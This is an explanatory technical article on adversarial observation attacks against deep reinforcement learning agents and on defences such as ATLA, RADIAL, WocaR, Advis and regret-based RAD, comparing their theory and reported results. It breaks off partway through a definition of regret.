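# Regret-based defences for deep reinforcement learning agents under adversarial attack, and where they fail

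## What is an adversarial attack on a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment so that it collects as much reward as possible. Deep reinforcement learning builds the agent around a neural network, and it has produced agents that play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars. But a change to a neural network's input too slight for a person to notice can greatly change its output, and in 2017 several research groups showed that agents share this weakness. An adversarial attack on an agent exploits this weakness or some other gap in what the agent has learned. The attacker deliberately changes what the agent observes, or the situation in which it acts, so that the agent earns less reward.

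Researchers have proposed many defences. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) train the agent to limit its regret, roughly the reward it loses because of the attack. How well such a defence works depends on what the attacker can change, by how much, and whether the attacker plans beyond the next step.

### What the agent learns

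The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which for a simulated robot might be the angle and speed of every joint. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent picks its actions using a policy, written π, which assigns each state either a single action or a probability for every action. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

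The value of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy only afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values obey the Bellman optimality equation. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, give it in a form that, without their index for the time step, reads:

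Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action, Q*, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that had Q* could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

Deep Q-networks (DQN) are the best-known value-based method. The network takes in a state and outputs one Q-value per action. Training uses stored past steps to move each Q-value towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. DQN suits tasks with a few discrete actions, such as Atari games. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method, so its network outputs the policy itself, as probabilities for a list of actions or a distribution over continuous motor commands. Training makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely.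 A cap in the training objective removes the benefit of moving far from the old policy in a single update.

A DQN agent behaves as before until a perturbation changes which action scores highest, and then it switches to a different action. A PPO agent that steers a robot, by contrast, changes its motor commands slightly with almost every change in its input, and the damage can build up over many steps.

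### What an attacker can change

An observation attack changes only the agent's input. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car's GPS, where a wrong reading does not change the car's actual location. Similarly, altered pixels in an Atari game do not move the ball inside the game. The harm comes from the agent's action, which suits the false observation but not the true state.

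An attacker can also be an opponent, a second player who makes legal moves and affects the victim through their shared environment. Such opponents have beaten even very strong game-playing agents. The third target is the environment. An adversary may push on a simulated robot during training so that the trained policy copes with changes in mass, length or friction. In the theory of robust Markov decision processes, the adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set.

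Suppose the attacker's behaviour is known and fixed. Against an opponent or a disturbance, the agent still sees the true state, so its problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. If the attacker instead alters the agent's observations, the agent does not see the true state, and the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, as Zhang and colleagues point out. These problems, in which the agent has to act on a guess about the true state, are much harder to solve.

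Most regret-based defences address observation attacks. Belaire and colleagues explicitly assume that the adversary alters what the agent observes but not the environment's true states or dynamics.

### The budget and the neighbourhood

If an attacker could replace the observation with anything, it could blind the agent, and no training would help much. Every threat model, a description of what the attacker can change and what it knows, therefore includes a limit on those changes. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single input feature in one time step.

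Belaire and colleagues write s for the true state and z for the observation that reaches the agent. The budget then defines a neighbourhood:

N(z) = { s : ‖z − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference in any one feature. In a true state s, the attacker may show the agent any z in N(s). Because distance is the same in both directions, an agent that receives z knows at most that the true state is in N(z).

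The budget is a proxy for the requirement that a perturbation escape notice. In Belaire and colleagues' example of a speed-limit sign, a false number may be undetectable and so belongs to the neighbourhood, but a stop sign in its place would be easy to recognise as false and so does not. The example fits the formula only loosely, because a small ε rules out repainting one digit, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, but allows a faint haze that changes every pixel slightly. The formula matches the intuition more closely when the features are distances and speeds, as in many driving simulators.

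Budgets also differ between papers. Li and colleagues set a single ε for the whole episode, so an attacker who uses it up early has none left for later. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a library for testing attacks and defences, measure the perturbation by its largest single change for agents that choose from a list of actions and by its overall length for agents with continuous actions. Even on the same task, Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, Zhang and colleagues attacked with ε = 0.075, while Belaire and colleagues report a comparison with ε = 0.15. A return under attack means little without its ε, and Mohan and colleagues describe the evaluation of robust agents as fragmented for reasons like this.

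### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Most of this work is based on the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a formal model from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020). It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of permitted false observations for each state and an attacker who picks from that set. With a budget ε, the set contains the observations within ε of the true state. The agent acts on the false observation ŝ, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s and the action taken.

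If the agent's policy is fixed, the model behaves well. The value of the policy under its strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in N(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · ( r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] )

The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Such processes have optimal policies under mild conditions, so there is a strongest attacker, which does the most damage possible from every state. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to search for it.

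Finding the best policy, given that the strongest attacker will respond to it, is a less well-behaved problem. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, that is at least as good as every other policy in every state. The 2020 paper proves that such a policy may not exist under the strongest attacker. Its proof uses an environment with three states, but a smaller case shows the reason.

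Suppose an agent acts once, going left or right, in one of two states, A and B, that lie within each other's neighbourhood. The reward is 1 for going left in A or right in B, and 0 otherwise. Without an attacker, the policy "left in A, right in B" gets 1 in both states. An attacker who can swap the two observations can reduce that to 0 in both. Always going left gets 1 in A and 0 in B whether or not the observations are swapped, and always going right gets the reverse. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected reward of one half in each state. No policy can guarantee a reward of 1 in both states against this attacker, so none is best in both.

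Several true states can produce the same observation, so changing the agent's response to improve it for one state can make it worse for another. The usual method of improving a policy state by state is therefore no longer guaranteed to work. The designer of a defence has to decide which state, or mixture of states, the policy should be good for, and usually chooses the state in which the episode starts. Memory can help because earlier observations carry information about the true state that the current one may lack.

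Zhang and colleagues (2021) illustrated both the weakness and the remedy in a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The agent used a table in place of a neural network, so its policy was exactly optimal, and the attacker could shift its apparent position by one cell. The attack repeatedly sent the agent into a trap, and it never reached the target. A solver for partially observable problems then found a policy with eight internal memory states that collected almost the full reward against the same attacker. The experiment separates two easily confused sources of failure. A neural network may misread a slightly altered input, which smoother networks help to prevent, but a policy can also be fragile however well the agent reads its input. The remedy does not carry over directly to larger tasks, because exact solvers of this type work only in environments much smaller than those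 in which deep reinforcement learning is used.

### Attacks that work one step at a time

The simplest attacks treat every time step as a separate problem, without planning ahead. One of these, projected gradient descent (PGD), comes from research on image classifiers. It searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the policy's loss, a measure of how far the network's output departs from the action it would otherwise have chosen. PGD takes several small steps along the gradient, while its predecessor, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large one. PGD is a *white-box* attack because the attacker needs the network's gradients; a *black-box* attacker can only watch the agent's behaviour. Against a DQN agent, PGD succeeds whenever it changes the chosen action, whether or not the change affects the agent's total reward.

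Maximal Action Difference (MAD), from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, suits agents with continuous actions, for which "a different action" is a matter of degree. It maximises the statistical distance between the agent's distribution over actions at the true state and its distribution at the false one:

max over ŝ in N(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

MAD needs the policy and its gradients, but it does not plan or require knowledge of rewards or the environment. The largest change in action may not be the most harmful. For example, a robot that swings a free leg too far may lose no reward.

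The same paper's Robust Sarsa attack chooses false observations by how much harm they would cause. Sarsa is a classic method for estimating the Q-values of a fixed policy from a record of its behaviour. The attacker runs the victim and learns Q-values for it, with a training penalty that keeps the estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. It then picks the false observation whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. The attacker needs the policy's gradients and the chance to watch the policy at work, but not any value function produced by the victim's training. Because Q-values include future rewards, the attack can tell a harmful mistake from a harmless one. But the Q-values are estimated without further attacks, so Robust Sarsa cannot set up a mistake now in order to exploit it ten steps later.

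### Attacks that choose their moment

An attacker who perturbs every observation is easier to detect than one who perturbs only a few, and much of the effort is wasted. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) shows this with Pong, where a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle but loses the point just before contact. The paper's Strategically Timed attack aims to minimise the agent's return while perturbing only a limited number of steps. Finding the best steps exactly is infeasible because an episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose them, so the attack uses a rule of thumb. The attacker compares the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions and, when the gap is large, perturbs the observation to try to make the agent take the least preferred one.

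Attacking only at chosen moments reduced the agents' reward in five Atari games as much as attacking at every step did, with about a quarter as many perturbations. The attacker needs the outputs of the victim's network to choose when to attack, and a way to craft perturbations against that network. The attack uses the agent's preferences among actions to estimate how much depends on the current action, without looking ahead. This is reasonable for a well-trained agent, but it works less well against a policy that spreads its probability evenly, because the gap between its action probabilities may stay small even when a great deal depends on the action.

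Lin and colleagues also built an attack that plans, called the enchanting attack. A model predicts future frames, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a state the attacker chose, and a series of perturbations induces the agent to take those actions. The agent ended up in the target state in more than 70% of attempts.

The Critical Point attack, from *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses a model of the environment to predict, over a short horizon, where the agent would end up after each possible intervention. The attacker then perturbs the observations only where the predicted damage is greatest. This requires a working model of the task, some definition of damage for that task, and access to the victim. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports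 that the attack needed to perturb one step in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and two in Pong and Breakout. A companion method, the Antagonist attack, needs no knowledge of the task. It uses a second agent that learns when to attack and which wrong action to induce, and it needed fewer than five steps in four robot-control tasks.

### Attackers that learn

Finding the strongest attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so the attacker can be a reinforcement learning agent. Zhang and colleagues built one in 2021, which later work calls SA-RL. It observes the true state, outputs a perturbation within the budget, and receives the negative of the victim's reward. Over many episodes it learns to lower the victim's total return, even if that means doing less damage now to do more later. It treats the victim as part of the environment, so it doesn't need the victim's gradients and only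 has to run the victim many times and observe its rewards.

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on undefended PPO agents in four robot-control tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. The figures are average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Task and budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
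| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The attacks rank in the same order by damage on every task, and on Ant and HalfCheetah the two strongest also cause different kinds of failure. Robust Sarsa leaves the robot more or less stuck, while SA-RL makes it run the wrong way. Other differences between attacks are less certain. On Walker2d, MAD does hardly any more damage than random noise, and the results for Robust Sarsa and SA-RL vary so much between episodes that their ranges overlap. Zhang and colleagues also tried many settings for these two attacks and reported the most damaging, which is appropriate for finding the worst case but gives both an advantage over the simpler attacks.

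SA-RL is hard to apply to images because its perturbation has as many dimensions as the observation, so for a video game it must learn to output a whole frame at every step. PA-AD, the attack introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), avoids this by splitting the task in two. A false observation matters only through the action it induces, so an observation attack amounts to a distortion of the policy, and an Atari policy has at most 18 actions. A learned "director" chooses the direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities. An "actor", which involves no learning, then computes a false observation within the budget that pushes them as far in that direction as it can.

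Sun and colleagues prove that the outer edge of what the budget allows always contains a distortion that does the most damage. PA-AD searches only that edge, so it has the same optimum as SA-RL and a much smaller space to search. Both attacks plan over the whole episode, but only PA-AD needs white-box access to the victim's policy. It doesn't need access to the dynamics of the environment. White-box access is easy to get for someone testing their own agent but hard for an outsider. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks across Atari and MuJoCo tasks.

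Both attackers are optimal only in theory. In practice, a neural network trained for a limited time only approximates the strongest attacker, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. A defended agent may keep its reward because it is robust or because the attacker was poorly trained, and its true worst-case return may be lower than the lowest return found in any test. Certification methods instead compute a lower bound on the worst case. Li and colleagues guarantee a minimum for a risk-adjusted version of the return, but only for policies that average over random noise in their input, and only against an attacker with one budget for the whole episode.

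## How are agents trained to resist attacks?

Some defences attack the agent while it is learning, so that it gathers experience under attack. Others leave its experience unchanged and add a term to the training objective that penalises fragile behaviour. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, call the first kind attack-driven and the second regularisation-based. Attack-driven methods usually need more training than regularisation-based methods, but how well the latter work depends on how closely the penalty tracks the reward an attacker could take away.

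### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. The trainer perturbs each picture, keeps the correct label, and updates the network until it classifies the perturbed picture correctly too. A reinforcement learning agent has no labels, so its training runs in a loop:

1. In each true state s, the attacker chooses a false observation z from N(s).
2. The agent picks its action from z, while the reward and the next state depend on s. The trainer records what the agent saw, what it did and what it earned.
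3. The trainer updates the agent on these records. Actions that earned more than expected become more likely the next time the agent sees something similar.
4. The trainer updates the attacker to lower the new agent's return, and the loop starts again.

With ν for the attacker and J for the expected return, the loop aims at

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

This is a maximin objective, because it looks for the policy whose worst-case return is highest.

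The naive version leaves out the fourth step and perturbs observations by a fixed recipe, such as the fast gradient sign method. Zhang and colleagues (2021) review early attempts. Some groups added attacked frames to the stored experience of DQN agents in Atari games, with little success. Others attacked simulated robots during training, using gradients from the critic, a network that estimates values. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training against stronger attacks and found that it did not reliably improve robustness. Belaire and colleagues say it is unstable and lowers the agent's performance.

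Much of the instability comes from the lack of labels. A DQN agent trains towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which it computes with its own network, so a perturbed s′ distorts the target as well as the input. The agent also produces its own training data, so a simulated robot that falls over in its first second under attack records almost nothing about how to run. The strength of the attack changes during training too, because the perturbations come from the gradients of a critic that is close to random at first. Even if training were stable, it would prepare the agent only for attacks like the one used in training. Zhang and colleagues consider the early gradient-based attacks too weak to produce a policy that withstands stronger ones.

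### Training against a learned attacker

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, restores the fourth step, with SA-RL as the attacker. In theory, SA-RL receives a large penalty for any false observation outside the neighbourhood, but in practice the implementation clips the perturbation to the budget.

The trainer freezes the agent and trains the attacker for a while, then freezes the attacker and trains the agent. Each side learns against a fixed opponent, which removes one source of instability but does not guarantee that training converges. An agent that adapts to the latest attacker can forget how to resist an earlier one. Belaire and colleagues list this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, among the drawbacks of such training.

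Memory can help an agent that has to guess the true state, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a policy built on a long short-term memory network (LSTM). They found it more robust than a policy that sees only the current observation. The strongest version of ATLA combines an LSTM with the smoothness penalty described below, and Sun and colleagues used that version as their baseline. A score labelled "ATLA" may therefore reflect the combined effect of adversarial training, memory and the smoothness penalty.

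PA-ATLA keeps the alternating loop but uses the PA-AD attacker, which needs white-box access to the agent. The trainer already has that access. Sun and colleagues, who developed both PA-ATLA and PA-AD, report that PA-ATLA needed fewer training steps than ATLA and earned a higher average reward across a range of attacks. It also did about as well as ATLA against SA-RL, the attacker that ATLA trains on.

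Both methods have to collect experience for two learners, the agent and the attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that this doubles the computation and the number of samples. They add that the attacker's learning problem can be harder than the agent's, especially when the observations are images.

### Keeping the action constant

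If the agent takes the same action for every observation in a neighbourhood, an attacker gains nothing by switching one for another. State-adversarial (SA) regularisation, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turns this idea into a penalty. It adds the following term to the ordinary training loss:

κ · E[ max over ŝ in N(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ) ]

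The Maximal Action Difference attack maximises the distance D, and the weight κ sets how much smoothness counts relative to reward. An agent trained with this penalty is therefore trained against that attack's objective, so a good score against the attack is weaker evidence of how well the agent resists other attacks.

The trainer can estimate the maximum with a gradient search or convex relaxation. A gradient search may miss the worst observation, which makes the policy look smoother than it is. Convex relaxation passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates lower and upper limits on the output. The true outputs may fill only part of the range between those limits, so this method can make the policy look less smooth than it is.

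The penalty has a theoretical justification, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restate with a corrected constant. Let π_wc be the policy as it behaves under the strongest attacker. The value gap, which is the return without an attack minus the same policy's return under it, then satisfies

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ ( 2 · R_max / (1 − γ)² ) · E[ D(π, π_wc) ]

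Here R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size, and D is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant equals 20,000, while two discounted returns can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the average distance is below 0.01. It explains why smoothness helps but gives no useful estimate of how much an attack would reduce the agent's return.

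Smoothness also does not keep the agent out of dangerous places. Liang and colleagues give the example of two routes home, one of which runs close to a bomb. The policies for the two routes may be equally smooth, but on the dangerous route a tiny change of direction is enough to hit the bomb. The right action also differs between some neighbouring states, and there a penalty for changing the action discourages correct behaviour.

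RADIAL, which Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, accounts for whether a change of action would do harm. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. In its loss, PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. RADIAL computes the same loss but replaces the new probability with a pessimistic one. Suppose an action has probability 0.6, and perturbations could move this anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. RADIAL uses 0.4 if the action is better than usual, as if the attacker had made a good choice rarer, and 0.7 if it is worse than usual.

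RADIAL's loss falls as the limits move closer together, and it falls most for actions with large positive or negative advantages. These advantages come from runs without an attack, so RADIAL can distinguish a harmful mistake from a harmless one, but it assumes that the agent meets no further attacks afterwards. Andam and colleagues' importance-sampling paper therefore classes both RADIAL and SA regularisation as methods that do not account for long-term effects.

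### Estimating the worst case

Another group of methods tries to calculate how bad things could get and then chooses actions with that in mind. CARRL, a method from 2020 for agents with a short list of actions, does this when the agent acts. It takes a trained DQN, calculates a lower limit on each action's Q-value over the neighbourhood of the current observation, and picks the action whose lower limit is highest:

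a = argmax over a of min over s in N(z) of Q(s, a)

The Q-values come from training without an attacker. Liang and colleagues point out that, with bounds of this type, an action that looks safe now can lead to a state where the next attack does great damage.

Their own method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), carries the attacker into the future. It trains a second critic, Q_worst, with a modified Bellman equation:

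Q_worst(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ]

A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that the agent would take for some observation in the neighbourhood of s′, and so the actions that an attacker could trick it into taking. An ordinary Bellman equation assumes that the agent makes the best choice at the next step, whereas WocaR's version assumes that the attacker chooses from this set. Liang and colleagues prove that the equation has a single solution, which is the policy's value under the strongest attacker. Because the environment's response depends only on the true state and the action, the critic can learn from experience the agent collected without an attack.

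In practice WocaR computes A_adv by convex relaxation, so the set may include actions that no attacker could cause. The exact solution over this larger set is a lower bound on the true worst-case value. Liang and colleagues count this as an advantage over ATLA, where a poorly trained attacker makes the agent look safer than it is. But the bound does not strictly apply to the critic that WocaR trains, because a neural network only approximates the solution and, with continuous actions, a 50-step gradient search only approximates the minimum.

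WocaR adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One makes actions with a high Q_worst more likely. The other is the SA penalty, weighted in each state by the difference between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. In Pong this weight is high when the ball is close to the paddle, so the network learns to be steadiest where a mistake does the most harm. According to Andam and colleagues, the published code leaves these weights out, although Liang and colleagues report an experiment in which the weights improved robustness.

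Liang and colleagues report that WocaR needed half the training steps of the ATLA methods on three of four MuJoCo tasks and three quarters on the fourth. Andam and colleagues remove the second critic as well. Their adversarial importance sampling, or Advis, estimates the worst-case return from ordinary runs. Importance sampling is a standard statistical technique for judging one policy from data that another has produced, by giving more weight to runs that the first policy would have made more often. Advis takes RADIAL's pessimistic probabilities as the attacked policy and weights each run by

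w = Π over t of π_wc(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

where π_old is the policy that collected the data. The average of w times the return estimates J(π_wc). Because the weight is a product over all steps, it reflects mistakes that build up, which RADIAL's step-by-step loss does not.

The product of these ratios is also the method's main difficulty. If every ratio were 0.9, the weight after 100 steps would be about 0.00003, and if every ratio were 1.1, it would be nearly 14,000. A few runs could then dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues limit this by estimating over short windows of a run, using lower-variance forms of importance sampling, and raising ε gradually during training to keep the attacked policy close to the real one. The attacked policy is also an approximation, because it shifts each action's probability in whichever direction does harm, and there may be no single false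 observation that would produce all of those shifts.

Advis can use its estimate to maximise the worst-case return, to minimise the squared value gap, or to minimise the gap only when the attacked return is the lower of the two. None of the three was best on every task. The third is close to what Belaire and colleagues mean by minimising regret, although Andam and colleagues do not use that word.

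Their comparison of the methods, each trained for two million steps on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, shows what the designs cost:

| Method | Extra environment steps | Extra networks | Long-term effects | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | – | – | – | 1.18 |
| Advis | No | No | Yes | 1.67 |
| SA regularisation | No | No | No | 2.19 |
| RADIAL | No | No | No | 2.40 |
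| WocaR | No | Yes | Yes | 2.49 |
| ATLA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.53 |
| PA-ATLA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.57 |

The figure for Advis was measured with a batch size close to that of the other methods. With more environments running in parallel, Advis took 0.87 hours. PA-ATLA spent 2.83 of its 4.57 hours collecting and processing experience, presumably because its attacker has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Sun and colleagues report that PA-ATLA needs fewer steps than ATLA, but it may still take longer. The designers of Advis produced the table using their own implementations of all the rival methods. They report that Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three tasks they tested. Without an attack, though, its return on Hopper was the lowest of the six defences, at 2,600 against 3,555 for SA regularisation.

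### Combining the penalties

Researchers had noticed that adding SA regularisation to other defences tends to make them more robust. Andam and colleagues offer an explanation in their paper on the unified view. For RADIAL they derive the bound

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −(1 / (1 − γ)) · E[ A(s, a) ] + α · E[ D(π, π_wc) ]

where the states come from runs without an attack, the actions come from the attacked policy, and α is another large constant. The first term is RADIAL's objective and the second is the SA penalty. RADIAL's term measures how bad the attacked agent's actions are in states that the unattacked agent visits. But an attacked agent soon ends up in other states, and the second term allows for the harm that could follow. The authors derive a similar bound for WocaR, again with the SA penalty in it.

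In Andam and colleagues' experiments, adding the penalty raised the worst return of both RADIAL and WocaR on all three robot tasks. The largest gain was WocaR's on HalfCheetah, from −89 to 4,397. That gain is measured against a modified WocaR, because Liang and colleagues' original design already includes a weighted SA penalty, which Andam and colleagues removed to test each part separately. In a similar test on Hopper, Liang and colleagues found that WocaR without the penalty still did better than the ATLA methods. The two groups used different code, different simulator versions and very different numbers of attackers, so it is unclear how much the worst-case critic achieves by itself.

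With no attack, adding the penalty also lowered WocaR's return on all three tasks. The largest drop, from 6,403 to 4,800, was on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. RADIAL's return with no attack rose on two tasks and fell on the third.

The same paper changes how the trainer sets the penalty's weight. Most methods keep it fixed after a search over many values. Andam and colleagues write robustness as a constraint instead, for example

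maximise J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ η · |J(π)|

so that η = 0.2 allows an attack to cost at most 20% of the return. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which rises during training while the constraint fails and falls once it holds. Since nobody can compute J(π_wc) directly, the upper bounds stand in for the value gap. They overstate it, which in principle makes the constraint stricter than η suggests, although the authors also drop some terms from the bounds and accept that the policy may violate the constraint as a result.

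On each task, one of these constrained methods had the highest worst-case return in the comparison. The designer still has to choose η. When Andam and colleagues tightened it from 20% to 10%, the constrained form of RADIAL's return on HalfCheetah under the Robust Sarsa attack dropped from 4,680 to 888.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

A weight between reward and robustness implies that an agent has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that this is mostly untrue. They restrict the attacker to an intrinsic neighbourhood:

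B*(s) = { s′ in N(s) : s′ has the same best action as s }

The best action is the one with the highest Q*, so an agent that knew Q* exactly would choose it whichever of these observations it received. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy under attack, so the defender doesn't have to give up any performance when there is no attack.

The argument assumes that neighbouring states share a best action, so it depends on how often they do. The two-state example in the previous section, where the best action is left in A and right in B, violates this assumption by design, as does the small grid in which Zhang and colleagues drove an exactly optimal agent into a trap. Li and colleagues reply that such states make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks, and that in their tests against the fast gradient sign method and PGD, the true and false observations usually shared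 a best action. But those attacks do not plan ahead, and an attacker that does can steer the agent towards the few states where the best action differs between neighbours. The share of such states is therefore a poor guide to how much time an attacked agent spends in them. The theory also assumes a finite set of actions. For a robot with continuous motor commands, the best action differs at least slightly between almost any two states.

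Li and colleagues then have to explain why ordinary DQN agents are so fragile, given that their training aims at Q*. Their answer is that DQN reduces the average Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. A network with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a few places, and an attacker can look for those places. They show that robustness requires a small *maximum* error:

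max over s, a of | r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ] − Q(s, a) |

No program can check every state, so CAR-DQN ("consistent adversarial robust" DQN) minimises a tractable substitute. CAR-PPO applies the same idea to policy probabilities. The diagnosis is useful, even if the assumption about neighbourhoods is too generous, because it separates harm that better learning could remove from harm caused by real ambiguity about the true state.

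### The complaint that led to regret

Belaire and colleagues designed RAD, a regret-based defence, because they were dissatisfied with all the defences available in 2024. They say that regularisation makes an attack less likely to succeed but leaves the agent just as vulnerable when one does. Their example is a simulated highway on which every agent scores about 22 without an attack. The Strategically Timed attack changed the RADIAL agent's action in only 5% of attempts, yet the agent's score fell to 4.16. The same attack changed the action of one version of RAD in 60% of attempts, but that version still scored 20.1.

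The contrast illustrates the idea well, but the RADIAL figures are odd. If the attacker's six attempts are a count per episode, a 5% success rate means an average of 0.3 changed actions per episode. At least 70% of the episodes should then have gone undisturbed and scored about 22. The overall average could fall to 4.16 only if the remaining episodes averaged around −37.

They object that maximin methods are too cautious and give up nominal return. In their own tests without an attack, CARRL scored 13 in Pong, where the other agents reached the maximum of 21, and 849 in BankHeist, against 1,350 for an undefended PPO agent. But in the highway task it scored 24.4, against 24.9 for an undefended DQN, so the loss varies a great deal between tasks. WocaR lost much less in the Atari tests by Liang and colleagues, scoring 1,220 against 1,308 in BankHeist and losing nothing in Pong.

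The third objection is that an agent trained against one attacker learns to resist that attacker but few others. Liang and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Walker2d, where a PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, while their own agent lowered its body. Belaire and colleagues tested the objection with random noise at ε = 0.15. On Hopper, the noise reduced PA-ATLA's return from 3,449 to 1,564, while the return of RAD-PPO, the PPO version of their method, fell only from 3,473 to 3,415. On HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA's return fell from 6,289 to 3,414, and RAD-PPO's from 4,426 to 4,387. Random noise is a weak attack, so losing about half the return to it would be a serious failure.

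Belaire and colleagues are proposing a rival method, however, and Sun and colleagues had already published much higher scores for PA-ATLA under random noise: 3,325 on Hopper at ε = 0.075 and 6,215 on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15. The later test on Hopper used twice the budget, which may explain the difference there. On HalfCheetah the budget is the same and the two papers report identical scores without noise, yet their scores with noise differ by 2,801. If Sun and colleagues' figure is right, PA-ATLA beats RAD-PPO on HalfCheetah with and without noise. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that PA-ATLA overfits, and its good results against SA-RL, an attacker it did not train on, suggest that it does not.

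## What does "regret" mean in these defences?

Regret is the difference between a benchmark return and the return an agent actually earns. Papers on robust agents use four different benchmarks: the same policy's return when nobody attacks it, the return of the best policy for each case, the return of a second trained agent, and the return of the best fixed choice over many episodes. Belaire and colleagues use the first benchmark, but most arguments for minimising regret come from work that uses the second, and some of those arguments fail for the first.

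### A road that looks clear

Suppose a self-driving car observes a clear road, but there may actually be another car ahead. The agent has four actions, and its reward depends on the true state.

| Action | Reward, clear road | Reward, car ahead | Value gap | Shortfall, clear road | Shortfall, car ahead | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Moderate | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
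| Slow | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

The value gap is the reward on a clear road minus the reward with a car ahead. The shortfall is how much less an action earns than the best action in the same state. The best action earns 10 on a clear road and 4 with a car ahead.

An agent that trusts its observation drives Fast. Maximin leads to Slow, because Slow's worst reward, 4, is higher than the worst reward of any other action. Minimax regret, in the sense of making the largest shortfall as small as possible, leads to Moderate. Minimising the value gap produces a tie between Slow and Stop, although Stop earns only a quarter as much as Slow in both states.

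### The value gap of a single policy

For a policy π, an attacker μ and an observation z, Belaire and colleagues define regret as

δ(z) = V^π(z) − V^{π,μ}(z)

V^π(z) is the return to expect if the observation is true and nobody attacks, and V^{π,μ}(z) is the same policy's return under the attacker. They then look for the policy whose largest δ over all attackers is smallest, and they call it a minimax regret policy. But V^π(z) does not depend on the attacker, so at the first observation z₀ the objective is simply

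min over π of [ V^π(z₀) − min over μ of V^{π,μ}(z₀) ]

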